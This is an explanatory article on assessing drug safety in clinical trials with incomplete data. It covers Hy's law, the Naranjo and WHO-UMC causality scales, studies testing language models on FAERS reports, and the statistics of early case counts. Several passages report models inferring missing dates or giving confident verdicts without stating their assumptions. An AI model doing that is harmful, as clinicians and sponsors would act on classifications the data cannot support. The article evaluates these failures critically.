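Hy's law is a rule of this second kind. It is named after Hyman Zimmerman, a liver specialist who noticed that drug-related liver-cell injury was far more dangerous when the patient also had jaundice. Before transplants were available, 10% to 50% of such patients died of acute liver failure. The liver has a lot of spare capacity for clearing bilirubin, so if liver-cell injury raises the bilirubin level, the damage is already extensive. Raised enzymes alone are a much weaker warning, since aspirin and statins can raise them but rarely, if ever, cause severe liver injury.

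The FDA gives Hy's law three components:

1. The drug injures liver cells, which generally shows up as more participants with ALT or AST (a similar enzyme) at three or more times the upper limit of normal than in the control group.
2. At least one of these participants also has bilirubin above twice the upper limit, without an initial rise in alkaline phosphatase (ALP), an enzyme that increases when something blocks the flow of bile.
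3. Nothing else explains the results, such as viral hepatitis, existing liver disease or another drug.

The first component describes the trial rather than the participant, so a blinded medical monitor cannot confirm it. The monitor can look for potential cases using the thresholds the FDA suggests sponsors use to list them in a marketing application. These are ALT or AST above three times the upper limit of normal, bilirubin at least twice the limit, and ALP below twice the limit. A bilirubin of exactly twice the limit meets the listing threshold but not the second component of the definition. The FDA still lists the 2009 document as final guidance.

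A mistake about one participant can affect the judgment of a whole drug. The FDA considers one Hy's law case in a trial database worrying, and two highly predictive of severe liver injury once more people take the drug. Trials of dilevalol, a blood pressure drug, produced two cases among about 1,000 people. The FDA did not approve it, and a later study in Portugal found fatal liver injury. A single case in the trials of tasosartan, another blood pressure drug, led to a request for a much larger safety database, and the developer abandoned the drug.

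### One participant, three sets of results

In a hypothetical trial, a man's ALT is six times the upper limit of normal. This is his first high result, and he feels well. His INR, a measure of clotting that rises when the liver is failing, is normal. The table shows cases that differ in what else the monitor knows, with each result given as a multiple of the upper limit.

| Known | Missing | Potential Hy's law case? | Consider stopping the drug? |
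|---|---|---|---|
| ALT 6, ALP normal | Bilirubin, still pending | Open: yes if bilirubin is 2 or more | Open: yes if bilirubin is above 2 |
| ALT 6, bilirubin normal | ALP | Settled: no, on this sample | Settled: not yet |
| ALT 6, bilirubin 2.5 | ALP | Open: yes if ALP is below 2 | Settled: yes |

Because the man's bilirubin is normal, no ALP result could make him a potential Hy's law case, so the monitor can classify him without waiting for it. ALP would still help in finding the cause. But that classification applies only to this blood sample, because bilirubin usually rises a few days to weeks after the enzymes. If an AI system writes "does not meet Hy's law" without the date of the blood test, someone who reads it a week later may assume it still applies.

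ALP matters much more when bilirubin is raised, because a gallstone in the bile duct can also raise bilirubin and usually raises ALP as well. A normal ALP would make the man a potential Hy's law case, while an ALP of three times the upper limit of normal would give his doctors reason to scan his bile ducts.

The answer can also depend on which version of the rule the monitor uses. Slides from a training course for clinical investigators, on the website of University of Maryland CERSI (2018), also require R, the ALT multiple divided by the ALP multiple, to be above 5. With ALT at 6, ALP must therefore be below 1.2. If the man's ALP comes back at 1.5, R is 4, so he is a potential case under the FDA's listing rule but not under the version in the slides. No further blood test will resolve this, so the monitor and the AI system both need information about which version the protocol uses.

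### When the action is settled and the label is not

The last column of the table follows the FDA's basic guide to stopping a drug, which does not mention ALP. The FDA suggests considering it in any of these situations:

- ALT or AST is above eight times the limit.
- ALT or AST has been above five times the limit for more than two weeks.
- ALT or AST is above three times the limit, and either bilirubin is above twice the limit or INR is above 1.5.
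- ALT or AST is above three times the limit in someone with symptoms such as fatigue, nausea, fever or a rash, or with a high count of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell.

When the man's bilirubin is 2.5 times the limit, the missing ALP leaves his classification uncertain but does not affect the case for stopping the drug. The FDA acknowledges that no prospective study had systematically tested these criteria, and describes them as close to current practice. A protocol may set stricter ones.

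After a first ALT or AST above three times the upper limit of normal, the FDA recommends repeating ALT, AST, ALP and bilirubin within 48 to 72 hours and asking about symptoms. This is right in all three rows, whatever the missing result turns out to be, and the retest should also supply that result. An AI system can therefore recommend it firmly while saying plainly that it cannot yet classify the case. If it instead gives a single verdict, such as "not a Hy's law case, continue dosing", it bases the action on a classification it cannot support.

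If the second set of tests confirms the rise, the FDA recommends close observation, with blood tests two or three times a week at first. If the site cannot provide this, the man should stop the drug. The decision may therefore depend on the fact that he lives four hours away and doesn't drive, which is unlikely to appear in a table of laboratory results.

The FDA wants sponsors to promptly report any potential Hy's law case as a serious and unexpected event, before they have ruled out other causes, so missing hepatitis tests are no reason for delay. The guidance does not cover a missing ALP as directly, but the laboratory can often measure ALP in blood it already has. If it can't, reporting the case and noting that ALP is missing seems safer than not reporting it.

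Other context can sometimes make up for a missing value. If a participant's enzymes were already high before the trial, the FDA's trigger for close observation is a doubling from that baseline. Suppose a repeat ALT is six times the upper limit of normal and the baseline is missing. If the protocol excluded anyone whose ALT was above three times the limit, every permitted baseline leads to close observation. The monitor can start it at once, and so could an AI system that had read the entry criteria. Without that exclusion, the baseline might have been four times the limit, in which case the ALT would not have doubled.

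### If every remote possibility counts

Taken literally, this test would leave almost nothing settled. The laboratory might have swapped two tubes. The man might have hepatitis E, which is relatively rare in the United States. The third component of Hy's law, that nothing else explains the injury, can never be fully confirmed, because new explanations appear. A case report form designed in 2009 would not have asked about COVID-19, its treatments or vaccination, but *The Impact of COVID-19 and COVID-19 Vaccination on Detection, Assessment, and Management* (2025), published in *Drug Safety*, proposes how trials should assess raised liver tests when any of these might be involved.

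In a case from Watanabe and colleagues, doctors want to know whether a 46-year-old man's acute pancreatitis is severe according to the Glasgow-Imrie score, which gives one point for each of eight abnormalities and counts a total of 3 or more as severe. Four items are known and all score zero. The other four, calcium, urea, albumin and the enzyme LDH, are missing. His total could be anything from 0 to 4, so the known results don't settle whether his pancreatitis is severe. One of the language models the researchers tested classified it as not severe, on the grounds that at least three of the four missing results would have to be abnormal for him to reach the threshold.

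The model may have been right about the odds. If each missing result had an independent 10% chance of being abnormal, the chance of three or more would be about 0.4%. At 30% each, it would be about 8%. But these abnormalities tend to occur together in very sick patients, so three at once is more likely than if they were independent. The model gave no estimate, and its final answer left out the assumption.

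A better reply to the objection is to ask how likely the missing information is to change the decision. *Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability* (Chen, Choi and Darwiche, 2014) describes a way to calculate this. The method considers every combination of results that the missing items could have and adds up the probabilities of those under which the decision would stand. This total is the same-decision probability, and a value of 100% corresponds to strict determinability.

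The probability that a decision would stay the same once the missing information arrived is different from confidence in the conclusion. In one invented example, a computer network has four sensors, and its operators act when the probability of an intrusion reaches 55%. Positive readings from the two weaker sensors put it at 60%, but there is only a 53% chance that the operators would still decide to act after seeing readings from the other two. In another pair of invented examples, the threshold is 50%. The decision has about a 78% chance of staying the same when the current probability is 77.5% in one example, but is certain to stay the same when it is 59.9% in the other. Likewise, an AI system that is 90% sure of its diagnosis may change its recommendation after one more laboratory result.

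Someone has to supply a probability for every combination, and the calculation becomes very demanding as the number of missing items grows. A sponsor will rarely have good estimates of these probabilities for a new drug.

When values are missing, an analyst can change the assumptions about them until the decision reverses, then judge whether those assumptions are plausible. *A Sensitivity Analysis Framework for Quantifying Confidence in Decisions* (2025) does this for a public health decision about lead levels among children in North Carolina. The standard analysis, which assumes that, given the recorded data, the chance of a value being missing does not depend on the value itself, favoured intervening. Other assumptions that the authors thought realistic reversed the decision, so they advise against having confidence in it. Trials are open to the same problem, because a participant who misses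 a blood test may have done so because they felt ill.

How unlikely a problem must be before the monitor can ignore it depends on how much harm a mistake would do. For the man with the raised ALT, an unnecessary retest means an extra trip and a blood draw, while missing a serious liver injury could kill him. In large studies from Spain and Sweden, which the FDA cites, about 10% of patients whose drug-induced liver injury came with raised bilirubin or jaundice died or needed a transplant. That risk justifies a retest even if the pending bilirubin will probably be normal, but it doesn't justify delaying every decision until someone has excluded hepatitis E.

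The strict test is still useful when a rule has a short, fixed list of items, as scores and laboratory criteria do. It needs no estimates, and ordinary software can run it before a language model writes anything. It can show that a gap is harmless, as with the baby's muscle tone, or identify the one result on which a recommendation depends. That result is often easy to get. The four missing values in the pancreatitis case come from routine blood tests, so the patient's doctors could order them instead of debating the likely results.

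## Judging whether the drug caused one participant's event

In the liver example, the monitor could stop the drug before anyone knew what had injured the man's liver. The cause still matters for other decisions, such as whether the sponsor must send an expedited report and what it tells the other sites. Doctors often judge the cause with either the Naranjo scale, which adds up points, or the WHO-UMC system, in which the assessor chooses a category. The two tools treat missing information differently, and recent tests of AI causality assessment mostly use one or the other.

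### The Naranjo scale

The Naranjo scale dates from 1981 and has ten questions. *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues, 2026) lists them in the instructions for its human assessors.

| Question | Yes | No | Do not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do conclusive reports already link the drug to this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Did the event begin after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | 0 |
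| 3. Did the patient improve after stopping the drug or receiving a specific antidote? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Did the event return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| 5. Could something else have caused the event on its own? | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| 6. Did the event return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 7. Did a test find the drug at a toxic level in blood or another fluid? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
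| 8. Was the event worse at a higher dose, or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9. Had the patient reacted similarly to this drug or a similar one before? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | 0 |

A total of 9 or more means the drug is a "definite" cause, 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". Totals can range from −4 to 13.

"Do not know" always scores 0, and "no" also scores 0 on six of the questions, so the total does not show whether anyone checked. A report with no questions answered scores 0 and is labelled "doubtful", the same label given to a report with good evidence against the drug. The scale defines "doubtful" as "likely related to factors other than a drug".

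The scale also suits established drugs better than new ones. Question 1 scores 0 for a reaction that nobody has seen before. Doctors rarely restart a drug after a serious reaction, and for a new drug they may not know what blood level is toxic. If questions 1, 4, 6, 7 and 9 all score 0, the total can't exceed 7. A reaction that first appears in a trial may then be rated "probable" at most, even if the evidence is otherwise convincing.

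### A rash with missing dates

In an invented trial of a gout drug, a participant develops a widespread rash. Rash is an established reaction to the drug (+1). The site has looked for infections, allergies and other medicines and found no other cause (+2), and a nurse has photographed the rash (+1). The report doesn't say when the participant took the first dose or when the rash appeared, so the timing question scores 0. The other six questions also score 0 because nobody has recorded the information needed to answer them. The total is 4, which means "possible".

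If an AI system assumes that the participant took the drug before the rash began, it adds 2 points and the rating becomes "probable". It might assume this because a site seems unlikely to suspect a drug that the participant had not yet taken. If he already had the rash at his screening visit, however, the timing question scores −1 and the total is 3. The rating is then still "possible", even though a drug cannot cause a rash that began before the first dose. The monitor therefore needs to see the answer to the timing question as well as the total.

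If the other answers stay the same, the total could be anything from 3 to 6 once the dates arrive, so the category can't be determined yet. The total is also one point below "probable", so a note that the rash faded after he stopped the drug would be enough to change the category.

The participant earns the 2 points for having no other cause only if the site looked for one. If the site had left his medical history blank, that question would score 0 and the total would be 2. An AI system could then assume that he had no other illness, or that the drug came first. Either assumption alone would raise the total to 4, which is still "possible". Both together would raise it to 6, which is no longer "possible", so a reviewer who checks each assumption separately might wrongly conclude that neither matters.

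In a trial, the date of the first dose should be in the site's records, and the participant may remember when the rash began, so a telephone call could be enough to determine the causality category.

### The WHO-UMC categories

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) in Sweden works with the World Health Organization (WHO) on drug safety. Their system has no points. The assessor weighs the whole case and chooses one of six categories:

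| Category | What it means |
|---|---|
| Certain | The timing is plausible, no disease or other drug explains the event, and it responds plausibly to stopping the drug. The event is a specific, recognized one, and it returns on repeat exposure if that test is necessary. |
| Probable/likely | The timing is reasonable, another cause is unlikely, and the response to stopping the drug makes clinical sense. |
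| Possible | The timing is reasonable, but a disease or another drug could also explain the event. Information about stopping the drug may be missing. |
| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and other explanations are plausible. |
| Conditional/unclassified | The assessor needs more data, or is still examining it. |
| Unassessable/unclassifiable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it or verify it. |

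The last two categories keep missing information separate from evidence against the drug. The rash with no dates would be "conditional" while the monitor waits for the site to reply, and "unassessable" if the site had lost its records. It could not strictly be "possible", because that category requires reasonable timing. So the same report is "possible" on the Naranjo scale and "conditional" in the WHO-UMC system. Readers can tell only from the second label that someone should find the dates.

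The WHO-UMC system leaves more to the assessor's judgement. UMC (2018) acknowledges that the wording of the definitions is critical and that assessors may therefore disagree.

### GPT-5.2 on reports without dates

The FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), which collects reports about marketed drugs, processed more than two million reports in 2025, up from about 780,000 in 2011. This growth is the main reason researchers want to automate causality assessment. In July 2026, Heckmann and colleagues published a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 723 FAERS reports. Three pharmacy master's students and a doctor at the drug company Novo Nordisk had scored the same reports on the Naranjo scale. The researchers treated these scores as the expert standard and compared the model's answers with them on every question except the first.

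The experts scored the timing question 0 in 99% of the reports because the treatment dates were missing. GPT-5.2 often scored it 2, inferring from the rest of the report that the drug came before the event. It matched the experts in 63.6% of reports, but its kappa was only 0.011, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

The model and the experts agreed 100% of the time on three other questions, about toxic drug levels, changes of dose and earlier reactions. Both scored every report 0 because FAERS reports rarely contain this information, so this agreement is no evidence that the model could interpret a drug level if it had one.

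In a subset of 100 reports, the model's final category matched the experts' in 45. The model classified 31 reports as "probable", while the experts classified none that way. The categories matched for only 22.9% of the reports that the experts considered "doubtful". Heckmann and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to assume plausible timing but not objective evidence. Only assuming plausible timing can raise a report's total, so it is the likelier reason for the extra "probable" cases.

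The model's total score for a given report was a very poor guide to the experts' total for it. The correlation between the two was only 0.08, even though their means across all the reports were close (2.88 for the model and 2.51 for the experts).

Some of the disagreement may come from the test, which handled missing information in three ways. On timing, the model could answer "do not know". On other causes, the researchers removed that answer to match how the experts had scored, so a report that mentioned no other illness or medicine could score +2 for having no other cause. On objective evidence, the prompt instructed the model to assume that doctors had done suitable tests whenever the event was observable. The model still gave 0 in 247 reports where the experts gave 1. The study counts these as disagreements, but a reader who finds no test result in a report has good reason to answer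 "do not know".

### The gain from 45% to 72%

The study's main result was that agreement on the final category rose from 45% to 72% on the same 100 reports. For each report, the researchers used a search procedure to choose the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. The search tried to maximize a score that measures how closely the model's answers and reasoning match the experts'.

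A sponsor could not choose temperatures this way for a new report, because the sponsor would need the experts' answers first. Heckmann and colleagues do not describe testing the method on reports that the search had not used.

Other results in the study also make the gain hard to attribute to temperature. Across reports, temperature had no systematic effect on agreement, and the model ran near temperature 0, the baseline setting, on 45 of the 100 reports. Two variants of the search reached 64% and 61% agreement on the same reports. For a new report, the baseline agreement of 45% is a more realistic expectation, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

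### MARCA and the instruction about missing data

*Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, October 2026) describes a system that divides the work among four AI agents. The first searches the medical literature, and the second checks the drug's label. The third decides whether the event is a sign that a doctor can observe or a symptom that only the patient can describe. The fourth writes a causality assessment and is instructed not to treat missing clinical information as negative evidence.

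A junior human assessor then read the agents' output and assigned the Naranjo points. The resulting categories agreed with the expert standard for 79.4% of 1,562 drug-event pairs (one drug matched with one reported event) from 215 FAERS reports. This figure describes a person working with AI. A junior assessor also drafted the expert standard, which a senior expert reviewed. If the same person assigned the points and drafted the standard, as the description suggests, the figure partly measures that person's consistency.

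| Agreement with experts | GPT-5.2 | MARCA with a human scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | 63.6% (kappa 0.011) | 96.8% (kappa 0.491) |
| Other causes | 74.1% (kappa 0.180) | 85.4% (kappa 0.269) |
| Objective evidence | 65.4% (kappa 0.220) | 96.8% (kappa 0.922) |
| Final category | 45.0% on 100 reports | 79.4% (kappa 0.587) |

The two studies used different reports, models and procedures, so their results in the table are not directly comparable. The pairs in the MARCA study are not independent, since a single report supplied 371 of them. The experts classified 867 pairs as "doubtful", so a system that gave every pair that label would have scored 55.5%.

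MARCA's high agreement on timing is consistent with its instruction about missing data. When dates were missing, the human scorer and the experts usually both gave 0, and Lopez and colleagues note that this shared default may explain part of the result. They did not run the system without the instruction, so its effect is unknown. But a rule for unknown dates is easy to add, and the GPT-5.2 results show what can happen when a model fills in missing dates.

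The experts' written procedure has a similar rule for other causes. The assessor may not give +2 just because a report lists no other illnesses or medicines. The report must show that somebody looked for another cause.

The near-perfect result on objective evidence is less impressive than it looks because the agent responsible for this question receives only the name of the event. It can distinguish a visible event, such as a rash, from one that isn't, such as nausea, but it cannot determine whether anyone examined the patient. The experts' procedure requires a documented finding, and the name of the event doesn't count as one. Since the experts agreed so closely with a method based largely on the name, they may have relied on it too.

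Most disagreements about the final category were between "possible" and "doubtful". MARCA rated 195 pairs "doubtful" that the experts had rated "possible", and 100 the other way round. The 195 would be the more dangerous errors if a sponsor treated "doubtful" as unrelated to the drug, because the sponsor might not report those events. GPT-5.2 mostly erred in the opposite direction.

Lopez and colleagues also tested whether it helped to show a model similar cases that experts had already scored. On 60 pairs, agreement with the experts about other causes rose from 65% to 83%. But they chose these pairs because the model's first answers had disagreed with the experts on at least one question, so almost any change was likely to look like an improvement. The example cases came from the same collection as the test cases.

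### A test that required complete dates

In *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (July 2026), Ha, Kim and colleagues gave four OpenAI and Google models 55 FAERS reports containing 337 drug-event pairs. They compared the WHO-UMC categories the models chose with the majority view of three experts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best overall, with 80.4% agreement and a kappa of 0.640. The experts had classed 61% of the pairs as "unlikely".

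The model did much worse on "possible". Of the pairs the experts rated "possible", it gave the same rating to about 28%, rated 40.5% "unlikely" and rated 31.8% "probable". Its F1 score for "possible", which combines the share of these pairs it found with the share of its "possible" ratings that were right, was 0.293 out of 1. Running the model again would rarely have exposed these errors, because its answers barely changed over five runs.

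Ha and colleagues suggest using models to sort incoming reports, with experts carefully reviewing those that the model labels "possible". But in their own results, the model gave a different label to about 72% of the pairs that the experts considered "possible", so sending experts only the cases that the model labels "possible" would miss most of them.

The study included only reports with complete start and end dates for every drug. The experts rated no pairs "conditional" and only one "unassessable". The study therefore measures how models weigh competing explanations when the dates are present, but barely tests whether they recognize when a report contains too little information to judge.

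Even complete dates can be wrong. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification*, asked models to pick the drug most likely to have caused the events in each of 50 FAERS reports with complete dates. In five of the reports, every drug's start date fell after the event. The recorded day of the month was always "01", which suggests that someone knew the month and filled in the day. The experts named no suspect in these five reports, and the researchers excluded these reports from the scoring. The models had to name one drug per report, so the study does not show whether they would also have declined to name a suspect.

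A placeholder date can also produce the opposite error, which is harder to notice because the report looks complete. Suppose a participant develops a rash on 10 May and starts a drug on 20 May. If the record gives only the month the drug was started and software stores it as 1 May, the drug appears to have come first, and the answer to the timing question adds 2 points.

The 50 reports are probably among those that Ha and colleagues used. Both studies come from a group at Ewha Womans University in Seoul, use the same sampling method and include 325 drug-level assessments. If the reports are the same, five of those in the WHO-UMC study also had unusable dates, yet the experts called only one pair unassessable.

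On the remaining 45 reports, the models named a drug that the experts also suspected 87% to 92% of the time. Pharmacy students did so 87% of the time, and the people who filed the original reports 78%. Jung and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched any drug the experts suspected, and the experts suspected more than one drug in 28 of the 45 reports.

### Finding the event and linking it to the drug

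In *irAE-GPT* (April 2026), Bejan, Wang and colleagues tested whether GPT models could find immune-related harms in patient records and decide whether a checkpoint inhibitor had caused them. Checkpoint inhibitors are the class of cancer drugs that the breathless man received. The data covered 100 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, 70 at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and 272 from seven trials sponsored by the drug company Roche. It is one of the few studies of this kind to use trial data.

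Among the trial patients, the models found 92% of the events that the trial records attributed to the drugs, but only 41% of their positive answers were correct, so a medical monitor would find about 59 false alarms in every 100 alerts. The results at UCSF were similar, with 86% found and 41% correct.

Vanderbilt's patients averaged 264 notes each, so a mistake on a single note could easily mark a patient as harmed. The researchers therefore counted an event only if it appeared in a minimum number of notes, from 6 to 18 depending on the model. They chose the minimums that worked best on the same patients. Even so, the models found only 57% of the events, and 42% of their positive answers were correct.

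Bejan and colleagues reviewed 261 notes that had been counted as false alarms. In 186 of them, the patient did have the event, but the note gave no cause or a cause other than the drug. A patient whose diarrhoea came from an infection, for example, could appear in the results as a case of drug-induced colitis. Another 44 notes mentioned an event only as a possibility or a risk, or as something that had happened to someone else. A further 22 alarms were real harms that the human reviewers had missed, so the models' true precision was slightly higher than reported.

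The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are several generations old by late 2026. Newer models may well link events to causes more reliably, although GPT-5.2 also added a connection between drug and event that was not in the report. Bejan and colleagues consider the false alarm rate too high for current use in identifying these events in patients.

The trial data were also unusually tidy. For each patient, the models read one narrative that the sponsor's physicians and scientists had written from the case report forms and further details from the sites, so the results don't show how the models would handle a two-line report on the day of a hospital admission. The researchers had selected the patients by searching the trial databases for possible immune-related events, which leaves unknown how many false alarms the models would raise among participants without such events.

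### How much experts disagree

All these studies measure a model against people, who often disagree with each other about causality. Heckmann and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Arimone and colleagues in which five senior drug-safety experts independently assessed 31 drug-event pairs. Their overall agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.05). Kappa was 0.12 on whether the assessor had adequately considered causes other than drugs.

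Experts agree more when they first settle on common rules. Ha and colleagues set a target kappa of at least 0.50 for their three experts, who missed it in a first trial run. After discussing their differences, the experts reached 0.641 on new cases and 0.762 in the main study.

The highest agreement between human assessors comes from an earlier study of small biomedical models by some of the GPT-5.2 researchers. In *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment*, Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues (2026) report that a pharmacist and a doctor agreed on every question in all 150 reports. This is so far from the 2007 result that the two were probably following very similar working rules. The best model matched their final Naranjo category in 63.3% of reports. Where evidence was incomplete, the experts often answered "unknown", while the models tended to answer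 confidently.

Low agreement among experts makes a model's agreement with them hard to interpret. Heckmann and colleagues argue in their GPT-5.2 study that 74% agreement on other causes may be close to what a second human would achieve. High agreement, however, may show only that a model has adopted the habits of one panel, including any tendency to fill gaps. Missing dates are a clearer test than most, because experts need not agree on the cause of a rash to see that nobody recorded when it began.

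### From marketed drugs to trials

Except for the seven Roche trials, the evidence in this section comes mainly from reports on marketed drugs and from hospital records. A completed trial file usually contains much more than a FAERS report, including doses, visit dates and laboratory results from before treatment. Heckmann and colleagues expect this richer data to allow a fuller test of their method, but they have not yet run one. The sponsor, though, had to start making decisions on the Monday after the arthritis patient's admission, when the information about her case was closer to what a FAERS report contains.

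The reasons for reporting also differ. People report an event on a marketed drug because they suspect the drug, so it is often right to assume that the patient took the drug before the event. Industry experts who advised on both the GPT-5.2 and MARCA studies reasoned that an event before exposure would not have been reported. That reasoning fails in a trial, where investigators report serious adverse events whether or not they suspect the drug. Under many protocols, they start collecting these events when the participant signs the consent form, which may be weeks before the first dose. A model trained on reports about marketed drugs could make the same assumption in a trial, where it is much less reliable.

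Neither tool addresses whether the participant received the drug, which the medical monitor doesn't know in a double-blind trial. The monitor can judge only whether the drug would be a plausible cause if the participant had received it, so an event in a participant on placebo could be rated a "probable" reaction to the drug. An AI system should therefore state that its assessment assumes the participant received the drug.

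The category assigned to one participant's event is also weak evidence about the drug. According to UMC's *Clinical assessment*, identifying a safety signal typically takes more than one case report, and events that are common in the trial population need a comparison between the arms.

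## Judging a pattern across the trial from early counts

A hypothetical trial is testing a drug for chronic lung disease in 200 people, 100 on the drug and 100 on placebo. The medical monitor doesn't know who is taking which. Four participants have been hospitalized with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. Each case, on its own, rates as "possible" on the Naranjo scale. An AI system that checks the safety database every morning calls the four cases a cluster and recommends pausing enrolment.

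The system may be right, but the monitor can't tell from the count of four cases alone. The monitor also needs to know how long people have been in the trial, how often similar people develop atrial fibrillation without the drug, how the cases divide between the arms, and how many more cases are not yet in the database.

### How many cases to expect

People join a trial at different times, so statisticians add up the time each person has spent in it. If the 200 participants have been in the trial for six months on average, they have contributed 100 person-years. The background rate is how often the event would occur in these people without the drug. If that rate is one case per 100 person-years, statisticians would expect about one case by now, or about three if the rate is three per 100.

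The Poisson distribution is a standard model for counts of rare and independent events. If the expected number of cases is μ, the chance of exactly k cases is e^(−μ) × μ^k ÷ k!. The chance of four or more is 1 minus the combined chances of zero, one, two and three cases. This is about 2% if one case was expected and about 35% if three were. Four cases would therefore be surprising at the lower background rate but not at the higher one.

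The length of follow-up matters just as much. The table keeps the same four cases and 200 people, and changes only how long those people have been in the trial.

| Average time in the trial | Person-years | Chance of four or more at 1 per 100 person-years | Chance of four or more at 3 per 100 person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 17 | 0.003% | 0.2% |
| 6 months | 100 | 2% | 35% |
| 2 years | 400 | 57% | 99.8% |

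Four cases would be alarming at either rate after one month, but after two years they would be ordinary at the lower rate and fewer than expected at the higher one. An AI system that receives the number of participants but not their start dates can't tell these situations apart.

A language model can do this arithmetic or pass it to ordinary software, but choosing the background rate is harder. A rate from a national registry may be too low for a trial whose participants are mostly over 70, and too high for one that excludes people with heart disease. A trial that records the heart's rhythm at every visit will also detect cases that ordinary care would miss. Published rates can differ by more than the factor of three in this example, as they do for pneumonitis in patients on checkpoint inhibitors. A model could choose a high or a low published rate and give a fluent justification for either.

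A total in person-years also doesn't show when the risk occurs. Two hundred people followed for six months and fifty people followed for two years each contribute 100 person-years, but if the drug harms the heart only after a year of use, the harm won't appear during the first group's follow-up.

So the monitor can't tell whether the count is unusual until someone settles the background rate, but some of the next steps are the same at either rate. The monitor should collect the four participants' heart tracings and cardiac histories, and can ask the data monitoring committee to look at how the cases divide between the arms.

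### How the cases divide between the arms

The committee can compare the two arms without an outside background rate, because the placebo group supplies one. If the drug has no effect and the arms have had equal exposure, each case is equally likely to fall in either arm. The chance that all four fall in the drug arm is then ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 6%. The next table compares this with a drug that triples the rate, which gives each case a three-in-four chance of being in the drug arm.

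| Cases on drug and on placebo | Chance if the drug has no effect | Chance if the drug triples the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 6% | 32% |
| 3 and 1 | 25% | 42% |
| 2 and 2 | 38% | 21% |
| 1 and 3 | 25% | 5% |
| 0 and 4 | 6% | 0.4% |

The 6% is the chance of a four-to-none split if the drug does nothing, which is easy to mistake for the probability that the drug is harmless. That probability also depends on how plausible the harm was beforehand. Suppose earlier studies suggested a 10% chance that the drug triples the rate and a 90% chance that it does nothing. A four-to-none split is about five times as likely if the drug triples the rate as if it does nothing, which raises the 10% to about 36%. That is worrying, but harm is still the less likely explanation. A two-to-two split would lower the 10% only to about 6%, so an AI system that reported "no imbalance between arms" as reassurance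 would be claiming too much.

The calculation also depends on the trial's design. If the sponsor assigned two people to the drug for every one on placebo, all four cases would fall in the drug arm by chance about 20% of the time. Exposure can also become unequal during the trial, because participants on placebo may leave early if they aren't getting better. If the drug arm has accumulated 60% of the person-years, all four cases would fall there by chance about 13% of the time.

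A blinded medical monitor sees only the pooled count, because the sponsor keeps the arms hidden to protect the trial's results. Pooling makes harm from the drug harder to detect, since only half the participants are taking it. With a background rate of one case per 100 person-years, a drug that tripled the rate would raise the expected total after six months from one case to two. A monitor who waited for a fourth case before asking the committee to look would still be waiting at six months 86% of the time, despite the tripled rate.

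### When there have been no cases

If n people have taken a drug and none has had a particular serious harm, the true rate of that harm could still be as high as about 3/n, an estimate statisticians call the rule of three. For 60 people, the limit is 3/60, or 5%. Early trials often have no cases of a serious harm, so a summary that reports "no events" can seem more reassuring than it is.

The rule estimates the highest event rate that is still plausible when no events have been seen. If each person has a probability p of the event, the chance that none of n people has it is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. With 60 people, the exact answer is 4.9%, and 3/n gives 5%.

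If a drug causes liver failure in one person in a hundred, there is a 55% chance that no one in a group of 60 patients taking it would be affected. If the rate is one in a thousand, which could still be too dangerous for a drug that treats mild arthritis, the chance is 94%.

The n has to be the number of people who took the drug. If 60 is the total enrolment of a trial with an equal placebo group, only 30 people took it and the limit rises to about 10%. The limit also covers only the period of follow-up, so 60 people who have each taken one dose provide no evidence about the risk from a tenth dose.

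### The cost of looking often

A committee that tests once for a difference between the arms at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when the drug has no effect. If it tests five times at equal intervals as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%. This is lower than the 23% for five tests on separate sets of data because each test reuses the earlier data, so the results tend to agree. Ten tests give about 19%, and a hundred give about 37%. An AI system that reran the comparison every week for two years would run roughly a hundred tests.

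Stopping boundaries keep the total chance of a false alarm at 5% by requiring stronger evidence at each look than a single analysis would need. Two are widely used. Pocock's boundary sets the same stricter threshold every time. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary is extremely strict early on, when a few events can swing the result, and relaxes almost to the usual 5% by the end.

| Look | No adjustment | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
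|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 5% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Total chance of a false alarm | 14% | 5% | 5% |

Both methods assume a fixed number of evenly spaced looks. A later refinement, alpha spending, sets in advance how much of the 5% false-positive risk the committee may use by the time a given share of the data is in. The committee can then add a meeting if something worries it, as long as the reason isn't the difference between the arms.

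These boundaries suit claims of benefit better than early warnings of harm. Four cases can't cross any of them, because the tests count an imbalance in either direction, and even four cases on the drug and none on placebo give a result of 12.5%. Pocock's boundary would need at least seven cases, all on the drug, and the first O'Brien–Fleming look would need nineteen. No committee should wait for nineteen strokes before raising a concern, so trials commonly set a looser boundary for harm than for benefit, and committees treat it as a guide alongside the details of the cases. A looser boundary also means more false alarms, which do damage too, since pausing enrolment in a cancer trial can keep a patient from a drug that would have helped.

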